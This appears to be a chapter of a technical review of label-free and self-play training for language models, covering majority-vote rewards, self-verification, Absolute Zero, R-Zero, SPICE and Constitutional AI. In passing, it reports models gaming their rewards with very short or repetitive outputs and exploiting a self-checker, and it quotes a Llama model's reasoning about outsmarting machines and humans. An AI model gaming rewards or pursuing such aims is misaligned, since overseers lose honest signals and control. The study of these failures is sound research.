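*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems in its main experiments. At first, the model scored as well on three competition tests when rewarded for matching the majority vote as when rewarded for matching an answer key, and sometimes better. The majority-vote run then fell behind. Its attempts agreed with the vote more and more often, but accuracy fell because the model was converging on wrong answers. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts. Some settings delayed the collapse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

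Four other rewards also produced gains and then a decline, but they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short outputs |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
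| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the predictions | Repetitive text |

The formulas account for the last three rows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003, so the easiest way to score well is to stop early. Averaging removes the advantage of short outputs, but repetitive text is easy to predict, so adding more of it raises the average. The vote avoids both shortcuts because it depends only on the final answer.

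The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with the average log-probability as reward. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong and trained the model on each alone. Each time, the same two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Those two had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were already close to switching. The result explains how a loop can sharpen the model's answers to every problem it sees and still raise its test score.

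Training stability depended on the number of problems. The researchers trained for 600 steps on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but runs on 512 or more did not. With three random seeds each, none of the runs on 32 problems collapsed and all of those on 512 did. The researchers suggest that a model can fit a few dozen problems with small, local changes, while hundreds of problems force a change in its general behaviour. In support, they report that after 600 steps the model's predictions had diverged from the original's by 0.057 with 32 problems and by about twice that with 512.

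This helps explain why TTRL succeeded, since an AIME test has 30 problems. It may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with TTRL on small test sets but got worse from the start when Zhang, Cheng and Chu trained it on a large dataset with other label-free rewards, though the difference in rewards may also have contributed.

One run used 32 problems on which the model's leading answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The votes cannot have taught the model which answers were right, so the training must have reinforced something else that raised the scores, as with spurious rewards. The model may have learned to format its answers better. *No Free Lunch* (2025), an earlier study of internal rewards, attributes the early gains to learning the expected output format, and the later losses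 to the disappearance of the hesitant, transitional words that a model uses when it reconsiders.

The timing of the collapse depends on the model, so it can serve as a measurement. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards agree with the true ones. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, and the Model Collapse Step predicted those gains better than pass@k did. Measuring this step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs it would replace.

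They describe the measure as needing no correct answers. Training doesn't need them, but their own definition requires comparing the rewards with the true rewards to see when agreement falls below 1%. The seven models also form two groups, one collapsing after 14 to 22 steps and the other after 112 to 195. A correlation across so few models may mostly reflect the difference between the groups.

### When a check beats a vote

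A model can also read its own answer and judge whether it is correct. On the question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five answers lowered the accuracy to 32%. Suppose instead that the model checks each answer, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 50% of all answers, and 0.32/0.50 = 64% of those are right, even though most of the model's answers to this question are wrong.

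Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a definition. Let f be the model that generates answers and g the model that checks them. The check gives output y to question x a score û(x, y), and a function w converts the score into a weight. For example, w may be 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the generator's outputs gives a new distribution,

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y)).

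If J stands for average quality on the task, such as the share of right answers, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

In the example, the gap is 64% − 40%, or 24 points. The gap is positive whenever the check gives right answers more weight, on average, than wrong ones from the same generator. For a model that checks itself, f and g are the same. If a model then learns to imitate the reweighted outputs with an error of at most ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε.

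A self-check can therefore succeed where confidence fails, but only if it uses something that didn't already determine the answer. In the Countdown puzzle, for instance, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some trial and error, whereas confirming that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 takes two operations. A model that often proposes wrong combinations may still check the arithmetic correctly.

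*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports training Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Countdown, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. Both did much better than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, a drop in the share of correct verdicts suggested that the models had begun to exploit the checker, but the share recovered and true accuracy kept rising. The paper classes this reward as external, though it is internal in the sense that the same weights write and judge the answers. For the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, success depended on the wording of the verification prompt, but an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both prompts tried.

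A model may be unable to perform even an easy check. Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from several families, sampling 128 answers per question. On school mathematics, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had almost no positive gap, although they got some answers right. With a suitable checking method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining. When they paired different models, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot. When models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

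A completed four-by-four Sudoku grid is trivial to check. Yet among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, could use its own checks to improve, raising its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. The smaller models gained practically nothing from their checks. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku grids. If so, a model rewarded through its own checks still depends on human writing to learn both how to check and how to solve.

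Repeating the process soon stopped working. On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models had become more accurate on single attempts but less likely to find a right answer in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues think the check rejected rare correct answers, so the models lost the variety that later rounds would have needed. Part of the improvement in the first round came from better formatting, not from the checks.

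### Checking facts

Recalling a fact usually involves no reasoning to check, so a model that has learned a wrong date will both write the date and approve it. Song and colleagues tested models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and found gaps below one percentage point at every model size, even for a model that answered 41% correctly.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers trained eight models on paraphrases of 150 facts they had invented, such as a cure for a made-up disease. Every model family learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to produce the answers but kept much of their ability to recognise them.

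Davidson and colleagues show the model a correct and an incorrect answer supplied from outside, whereas Song and colleagues have it choose among answers it wrote. In a closed loop, a model that would recognise the name of the cure gains nothing from that ability if it never writes the name, because there is no correct answer to select. The ability helps only when someone else supplies the candidate answers, or when the model occasionally writes the right one in a large sample.

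Davidson and colleagues also changed some facts after the models had learned them. The models switched to producing the new answer but still approved the old one, since no training text had said it was now false. A loop that relied on the models' approval would reward outdated and current answers equally.

### Training the checker

Repeated self-improvement uses up the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, so an obvious remedy is to improve the checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions were right, with no reward for solving anything. The models still got better at solving problems. Their average scores over six mathematics tests were 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained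 in the usual way to produce right answers. The largest needed only about a quarter as many tokens per problem as its conventionally trained counterpart.

Training a model to solve problems did not reliably make it a better judge of solutions. The smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions stayed almost unchanged, at 46%, when it was trained to solve, but rose to 62% when it was trained to judge. Learning to solve made the middle model a worse judge. This fits with how quickly the gap closes in a loop that updates the model only as a solver.

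But Chen and colleagues still relied on reference answers. A program compared each solution with a reference answer to determine whether the model's verdict was right. Their results show that using an answer key to train a model to judge solutions can help as much as using it to train the model to produce them, but not that a model can become a better judge on its own.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much self-training loses without the answer key. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible solutions, but checking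 one takes a single pass through the statements. The puzzles should therefore suit a model that checks its own work, and a program can generate them with answers known to be correct.

The strict version of the loop used only a model and a set of puzzles without solutions. The model wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, and kept those on which its verdicts mostly agreed. Training then made the accepted solutions more likely than the rejected ones. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, had the following average accuracy:

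| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-checking | 40.7% |
| Self-checking with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Three rounds of self-checking | 44.1% |
| Self-checking on easy puzzles first, then harder ones | 44.8% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| Best result with true answers | 53.3% |

So one round of training with true answers did better than the most elaborate closed loop. The two sources of signal also combined well. A round of self-checking followed by a round with true answers reached 53.2%, and it beat one round of self-checking alone by 11 to 14 points on easy, medium and hard puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, this combination solved 30.2%, while none of the closed loops in the same comparison got much above 20%.

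Model size again affected the results. A model with one billion parameters gained only 0.6 points from self-checking, while one with 12 billion, using feedback and revision, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true answers. Qi and colleagues note that this took a great deal of computation. It is still the best evidence here that a capable enough model can do without an answer key on a task whose solutions are easy to check. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so people had influenced their judgement before the loop began. Gains were modest on more varied reasoning problems, and performance sometimes got worse.

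### Labels that predict one another

All the methods so far judge answers to one question at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a whole set of labels that makes sense together, a method they call internal coherence maximisation. The task might be to mark each of several hundred solutions as correct or incorrect. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

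α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability the model gives to that label after reading the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

The first part rewards labels that follow a pattern the model can pick up from examples. On its own, it could be trivially satisfied by giving every example the same label. The second part rules this out with simple logic. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. The search starts with a handful of random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time and repairs contradictions, usually keeping a change only if the total goes up. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

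Wen and colleagues compared this with training on labels from people. The model's own labels worked about as well as correct ones for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and for telling true claims from common misconceptions. They worked better than labels from crowdworkers, who make mistakes and disagree, for choosing the more helpful of two replies. The comparison with crowdworkers matters more in practice because correct labels for helpfulness don't exist.

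People still supplied the examples, the question to ask about them and the rules for contradictions. The model had already learned the idea of a correct solution from many examples in pretraining. The formula does not score correctness higher than any other consistent pattern. Labels that separated long solutions from short ones would also predict one another well, so the method finds the intended labels only if correctness is the pattern that stands out most to the model.

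Wen and colleagues tested this limit with a preference that no model could have guessed. They imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. When they used the method to identify which poems that person would choose, it did no better than chance.

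## Models that write their own training tasks

A model that judges its own answers still needs questions. In most of the loops that relied on votes, confidence or self-checks, people wrote either the questions or a program to generate them. A model can write questions too, but then nobody knows the answers, and many of the questions may not be worth practising on. Such a loop needs one signal to grade the answers and another to guide the model towards useful questions.

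### Tasks built from Python programs

In Zhao and colleagues' system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model is both proposer and solver, and all its tasks concern small Python programs. For example, a program might add up the digits of a whole number, so that the input 482 gives the output 14. The program, input and output form a triple, and the model practises working out one part from the other two.

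In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and 482, and has to predict 14 without running anything. In an abduction task, it gets the program and 14, and has to find any input that produces 14, such as 59. In an induction task, it gets half of the proposer's input-output pairs with a short description, and has to write the program. That program must also get the hidden pairs right, so one that only stores the visible answers fails.

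The loop starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Before any training, the base model writes 256 valid programs with inputs, using this example and then its own earlier attempts as patterns. Zhao and colleagues say the loop could have started without the example.

In each round, the proposer reads some of its earlier tasks and writes new ones that should differ from them. Python then checks three things. The program has to run without an error and return something. It can't use certain packages that might damage the system it runs on. It also has to return the same output twice, since a program with random outputs has no fixed answer. (A program that returns a coin toss would slip through half the time.)

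Python also computes the answer, so nobody has to supply it. As with the factoring exercises, producing a task and its answer can be much easier than solving the task.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate r over several attempts:

reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 if r = 0 or r = 1.

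Two successes in eight attempts give r = 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. Zero or eight successes give a reward of 0. One success gives 0.875, but a task that hard often produces no successes. If each of the eight attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the proposer gets the highest average reward from tasks that the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time.

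Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it measures difficulty. For example, a program could scramble a number through a thousand rounds of arithmetic, return whether the result is odd, and pass every check. A solver that can only guess would be right half the time, so the proposer would receive a reward of about 0.5 for a task from which the solver learns nothing.

### What the Python tasks improved

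Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
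| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The last column is the difference between the reported averages. For the two largest Coder models, the gains in the paper's table are 0.3 points higher.

Larger Coder models gained more, mostly in mathematics, although all the training tasks were about code. Some of this gain probably isn't new mathematical skill. The 14-billion-parameter model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one, which suggests that something other than ability, such as the format of its answers, was lowering its score. Random rewards also produce gains in Qwen2.5 models, and part of the improvement here may be of the same kind.

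After self-play, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 50.4, the highest of any model its size in the comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned from 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and self-play starting from that same model reached only 46.8. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning on curated problems averaged 20.5, also slightly better than self-play.

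The Llama version once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems still need oversight. Python checks only the final answer, so this reward would not discourage such text in the reasoning.

No task or answer came from outside the loop, apart from the one-line seed. People still supplied the pretrained base model, the Python interpreter, the prompts for each role, the three types of task, the reward formulas and the list of forbidden packages. These choices confined the tasks to short Python programs with fixed outputs, although the paper describes the distribution of tasks as entirely self-generated. People also wrote the benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used to judge the result a success.

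Some of the human choices mattered more than the proposer's reward. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the full system averaged 46.8. The average fell to 43.8 without either induction tasks or earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt, when each was removed separately. It fell to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and did not reward the proposer. A base model with a suitable prompt is therefore already a useful proposer.

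*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), an independent study, examined the system on the two smaller Coder models. The self-play models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts per problem. The base models did better with many attempts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary reinforcement learning, though the self-play models fell less far behind their base models. Chae and colleagues suspect that the changing tasks preserve some variety in the solutions.

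They also argue formally that self-play cannot produce solutions that have zero probability under the base model. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The argument matters for solutions that are too unlikely to appear during training, but practice on easier tasks can make some of those likely enough.

Chae and colleagues tested whether the proposer kept raising the difficulty. They took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had models attempt each one eight times. Later tasks were harder, but the model's outputs also became less varied during training. They lost variety faster when the proposer was trained along with the solver.

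### Answers from a vote or a document

The Absolute Zero Reasoner works only where a program can compute the answer. R-Zero avoids this limit by treating the answer its Solver gives most often as correct. Huang and colleagues report the following averages over seven mathematics tests. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with further pretraining.

| Starting model | Before training | Questions from an untrained Challenger | Full R-Zero |
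|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

The first row implies a gain of 7.36 points. The gain in the paper's abstract is 6.49, which matches a final score of 49.07 given elsewhere in the paper. Training the Challenger made a large difference for Qwen3-4B-Base, but Qwen3-8B-Base got about two thirds of its gain from an untrained Challenger.

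After pretraining, R-Zero's only outside information is the prompts and formulas that people wrote. Huang told VentureBeat that the method could lead to AI "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data". But a vote among the model's own answers cannot supply new facts about the world. A model might work out new mathematics, but higher scores on school competitions are not evidence that it has.

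*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) added human records to the loop by using 20,000 documents from the web. One model again has both roles. As Challenger, it reads a passage and writes a question whose answer it takes from the text. As Reasoner, it has to answer the question without seeing the passage, so it lacks information that the Challenger had, even though both have the same weights.

One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger wrote a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote one about an alien moon of the same size, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question was how far away the star is. The Reasoner has to work out the answer from the ratio of sizes and distances, while the Challenger can take it from the passage, which gives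 149.6 million km for the Sun.

The Challenger's reward depends on the variance V of eight right-or-wrong results, where V = r(1 − r):

reward = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The three systems' formulas reward quite different tasks when applied to the same eight attempts. In the R-Zero column, which leaves out the repetition penalty, a match is an attempt that agrees with the most common answer.

| Matching answers out of eight | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
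|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Liu, Jin and colleagues tried several such rewards in their own system with Qwen3-4B-Base. The system averaged 44.9 with their formula, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. Chae and colleagues found the opposite in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, where a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate lowered validation accuracy by 2%. The best target difficulty seems to depend on the rest of the system.

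Liu, Jin and colleagues also reran the two earlier systems from their public code. These are averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

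On the seven mathematics tests that both papers used, the rerun of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base averages 45.0, almost five points below the score Huang and colleagues report. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain the gap, but if so, their effect is about as large as the gains under discussion.

The documents account for only part of SPICE's gain. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 35.8 before training, 40.7 after training without documents, and 43.9 after training with them, so training without documents produced more than half of the improvement. The content of the documents also affected the results. Mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics average (53.4) and the worst general reasoning average (29.8), while general documents alone gave 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general reasoning.

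A document also doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. SPICE accepts any correctly formatted question without separately checking that the answer follows from the passage. If the Challenger misreads the text, training rewards the Reasoner for repeating the mistake.

Other outside programs can take Python's place. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, which uses optimisation software, a type of program that finds the best plan under stated constraints. OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks without expert annotations, close to the best methods that use them. When the model that attempts the problems was trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward, the average was 68.0%, slightly below the 69.1% reached without training that model at all. A reliable outside program is therefore not enough if its output is poorly converted into a reward.

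### Why the loops stall

Training makes the proposer write more of whatever kind of task earns a high reward. R-Zero counters this by grouping the questions in a batch by shared wording and penalizing questions in larger groups more. If a group makes up a quarter of the batch, each question in it has 0.25 subtracted from its reward. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.07 in mathematics with this penalty and 45.76 without it. Shared wording is a crude measure of similarity, since a problem about trains and a problem about water tanks can require the same calculation.

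A proposer can become repetitive even when its reward favours variety. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, a proposer wrote Countdown puzzles and received a small bonus for varying them. It still settled on a single, hard difficulty level, and the solver averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% after training on a fixed set of puzzles. The Absolute Zero proposer, by contrast, tends to write trivial problems like the identity function it started from, according to Liu, Qi and colleagues.

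R-Zero's reward for difficulty also makes its majority-vote answers less reliable. The Challenger's reward is highest when only half of the Solver's answers agree, and a majority vote is less trustworthy in that case than when nearly all agree. This helps explain why the majority answers became less accurate as the problems got harder. Mathematics scores eventually declined for every model size that Huang and colleagues tried. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first iteration, while the largest, with four billion, improved for three iterations.

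A loop that checks answers by running Python avoids accepting wrong ones but can still run out of useful tasks. Liu, Qi and colleagues used the Absolute Zero code to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for nine rounds. On abduction tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Since a wrong answer loses at least half a point, the solver must have been right at least 96% of the time by the end. Over the same rounds, the proposer's average reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46.

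The reward formula explains much of that fall. At a success rate of 96%, eight independent attempts at a task all succeed 72% of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward for it. The tasks had become too easy for the solver, and the higher reward for harder ones had not been enough to make the proposer write sufficiently hard tasks. The solver still made many mistakes on deduction and induction tasks, so this failure need not affect all types of task at once.

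### Conditions for lasting improvement

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-training loops stall because they produce more data without producing more that the learner can use. They measure the usable part as epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. In one experiment, three proposer models wrote Python tasks, and solver models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from them. Stronger proposers wrote data with more structure, and induction tasks had far more structure than the other types of task. As the solvers got larger, the measured structure first rose and then fell. Liu, Qi and colleagues think the largest solvers memorised the tasks instead of finding patterns in them.

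In the nine-round run, epiplexity didn't rise steadily, even when rewards did. For induction tasks, it was about 76,000 bits in five rounds and about 460,000 in the other four. A gradual change in the tasks is unlikely to produce two separate levels. The method trains on the data several times and bases its estimate on the pass that gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data could change which pass it uses and shift the estimate a lot. The run shows that a rising reward is a poor guide to epiplexity, but it is weak evidence about whether the tasks improved.

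Liu, Qi and colleagues use this account to derive three conditions for lasting improvement. The solver's capacity has to grow, new information has to come in from outside, and proposing and checking tasks have to be easier than solving them. They call their own experiments diagnostic and did not train a system that meets all three conditions, so support for each condition has to come largely from elsewhere.

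Larger models keep improving for longer. In R-Zero, the four-billion-parameter model improved for longer than the smallest one. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the smallest Coder model's performance on tasks like those it trained on levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger models continued to improve. But these models differ in what they learned in pretraining as well as in size, and none grew during training. There is better evidence that more computation per answer helps, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when its developers doubled the limit on the length of its reasoning. Growth isn't always necessary, though, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players with a network of constant size.

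SPICE does better than the same loop without documents, which supports the view that such loops need outside information. Liu, Qi and colleagues expect a model to exhaust a fixed collection, so they propose that the system look for new sources based on what the solver gets wrong. A model clearly needs outside information to learn facts about the world.

It is much less clear that closed loops stall early in mathematics and programming. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a self-play loop for images and text that uses no external data. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three iterations, and its average score reached 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. Five iterations are not many, but the result is evidence that closed loops don't always stall almost immediately.

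The requirement that the roles be unequal has the strongest support. In induction tasks, the solver has to reconstruct a program that Python only has to run. These tasks had the most structure by Liu, Qi and colleagues' measure, and leaving them out lowered the score of Zhao and colleagues' system by three points. AlphaZero also fits because, although its two players are equals, scoring a finished game is far easier than playing one well.

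Liu, Qi and colleagues add that the proposer has to improve along with the solver, but the evidence for this is mixed. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the Absolute Zero Reasoner's score by only 1.4 points, but it lowered R-Zero's score on Qwen3-4B-Base by 4.9 points. In SPICE, the same base model scored slightly lower with a fixed 32-billion-parameter question-writer (43.0) than with its own evolving Challenger (44.9).

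They also acknowledge that their method of unequal roles currently works only where answers are easy to check. Asking for a letter of condolence takes one line, but judging the letter may take as much skill as writing it. Checking is not necessarily easy in *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a judge to the challenger and solver, or in *G-Zero*, which applies self-play to open-ended writing.

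## AI judges and the principles they apply

Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key and produce nothing that can be tested by running code. Majority voting doesn't work either, because ten letters from the same model will all differ. A person or a model has to judge which is best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, except that a model makes the comparisons, usually by applying a standard that people have written.

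### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, even with harmful requests.

In the first stage, this model corrects its own replies. In one example, it recommended an app when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to have it identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They used a second instruction to have it rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking. Each pair of instructions like this is called a principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of four successive revisions per request.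 They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies and ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each request, and a feedback model chooses between them. The feedback model, usually a pretrained language model without further training, reads the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing replies, and the two replies as options A and B. Its probabilities for the two options, scaled to add up to 100%, become the label. If it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.15, the label is 80% for A and 20% for B. The researchers also tried having a helpful model reason in writing before it chose. This made the model almost certain of its choice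 every time, so they limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which stopped the final assistant from learning extreme replies.

A preference model then learns to give every reply a score s that fits the labels. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, reply A is better than reply B with probability

σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A lead of 1.39 corresponds to 80%. Finally, the fine-tuned model goes through reinforcement learning with this score as its reward.

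Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, and it was almost never evasive. But Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explains its objections over an equally harmless one that dodges the question. The human labels came from an earlier period without this instruction, when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions.

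### What people supplied and what the principles add

People remained involved in most parts of the procedure.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | None |
| Worked examples in the instructions | A small set | None |
| Requests meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335, plus 491,142 for reinforcement learning |
| Requests for ordinary help | 135,296 | 474,300 for reinforcement learning |
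| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | None | 182,831 |

People made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the preference model. They also wrote most of the pretraining text. Crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the finished models.

Under one principle, the feedback model should choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The full principle is 23 words long, and 16 of that length would total about 370 words. They could replace 182,831 human labels because the feedback model had already learned from human writing what people call wise, ethical or polite, whereas a network with random weights could not interpret the principles at all.

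Two results support this explanation. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of replies that the researchers had ranked, and larger models chose the better reply more often. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The questions were the same for every model size, so the improvement had to come from the models. The researchers also varied the number of principles used for revision and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Many of the principles were similar, so their content may still matter, but no single principle can have contained most of the information about harm.

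A principle specifies which of the judge's concepts to apply. Wen and colleagues' method could not discover a preference for poems that mention the sun, but a model that has the concepts "sun" and "poem" could have applied that preference if given a sentence stating it.

A sceptic could say that this only moves the human contribution elsewhere. Judgements about harm now come from the researchers who chose the principles and the people who wrote the pretraining text, who never knew it would be used this way, instead of from annotators who read particular replies. Bai and colleagues accept much of this. They want to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it, and they argue that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if they leave them unstated.

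But the remaining work is to write 16 principles, which anyone can read, rather than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody could survey and summarize. Principles are also easier to change. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and it didn't require a new round of labelling. The drawback is that a careless phrase in a principle affects far more labels than an annotator's slip, because with 16 principles drawn at random, each is applied to about 11,400 of the comparisons.

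### Self-rewarding language models

A fixed judge doesn't improve as the model being trained improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) therefore had one model both write replies and judge them, so that training could improve both skills.

In "Self-Rewarding Language Models", researchers first fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people had ranked. They added 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model scored replies and explained its scores. They kept a judging example only if its scores put the replies in the same order as the human rankings, so the judge learned what to look for from human labels.

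The judge applies a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. This rubric gives one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question and for answering it usefully. The fourth point requires a well-organised reply written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires an expert, engaging reply tailored to the question. Breaking quality into parts makes a score easier to explain, but the score reflects only the listed criteria, and none of these five explicitly requires the reply to be true.

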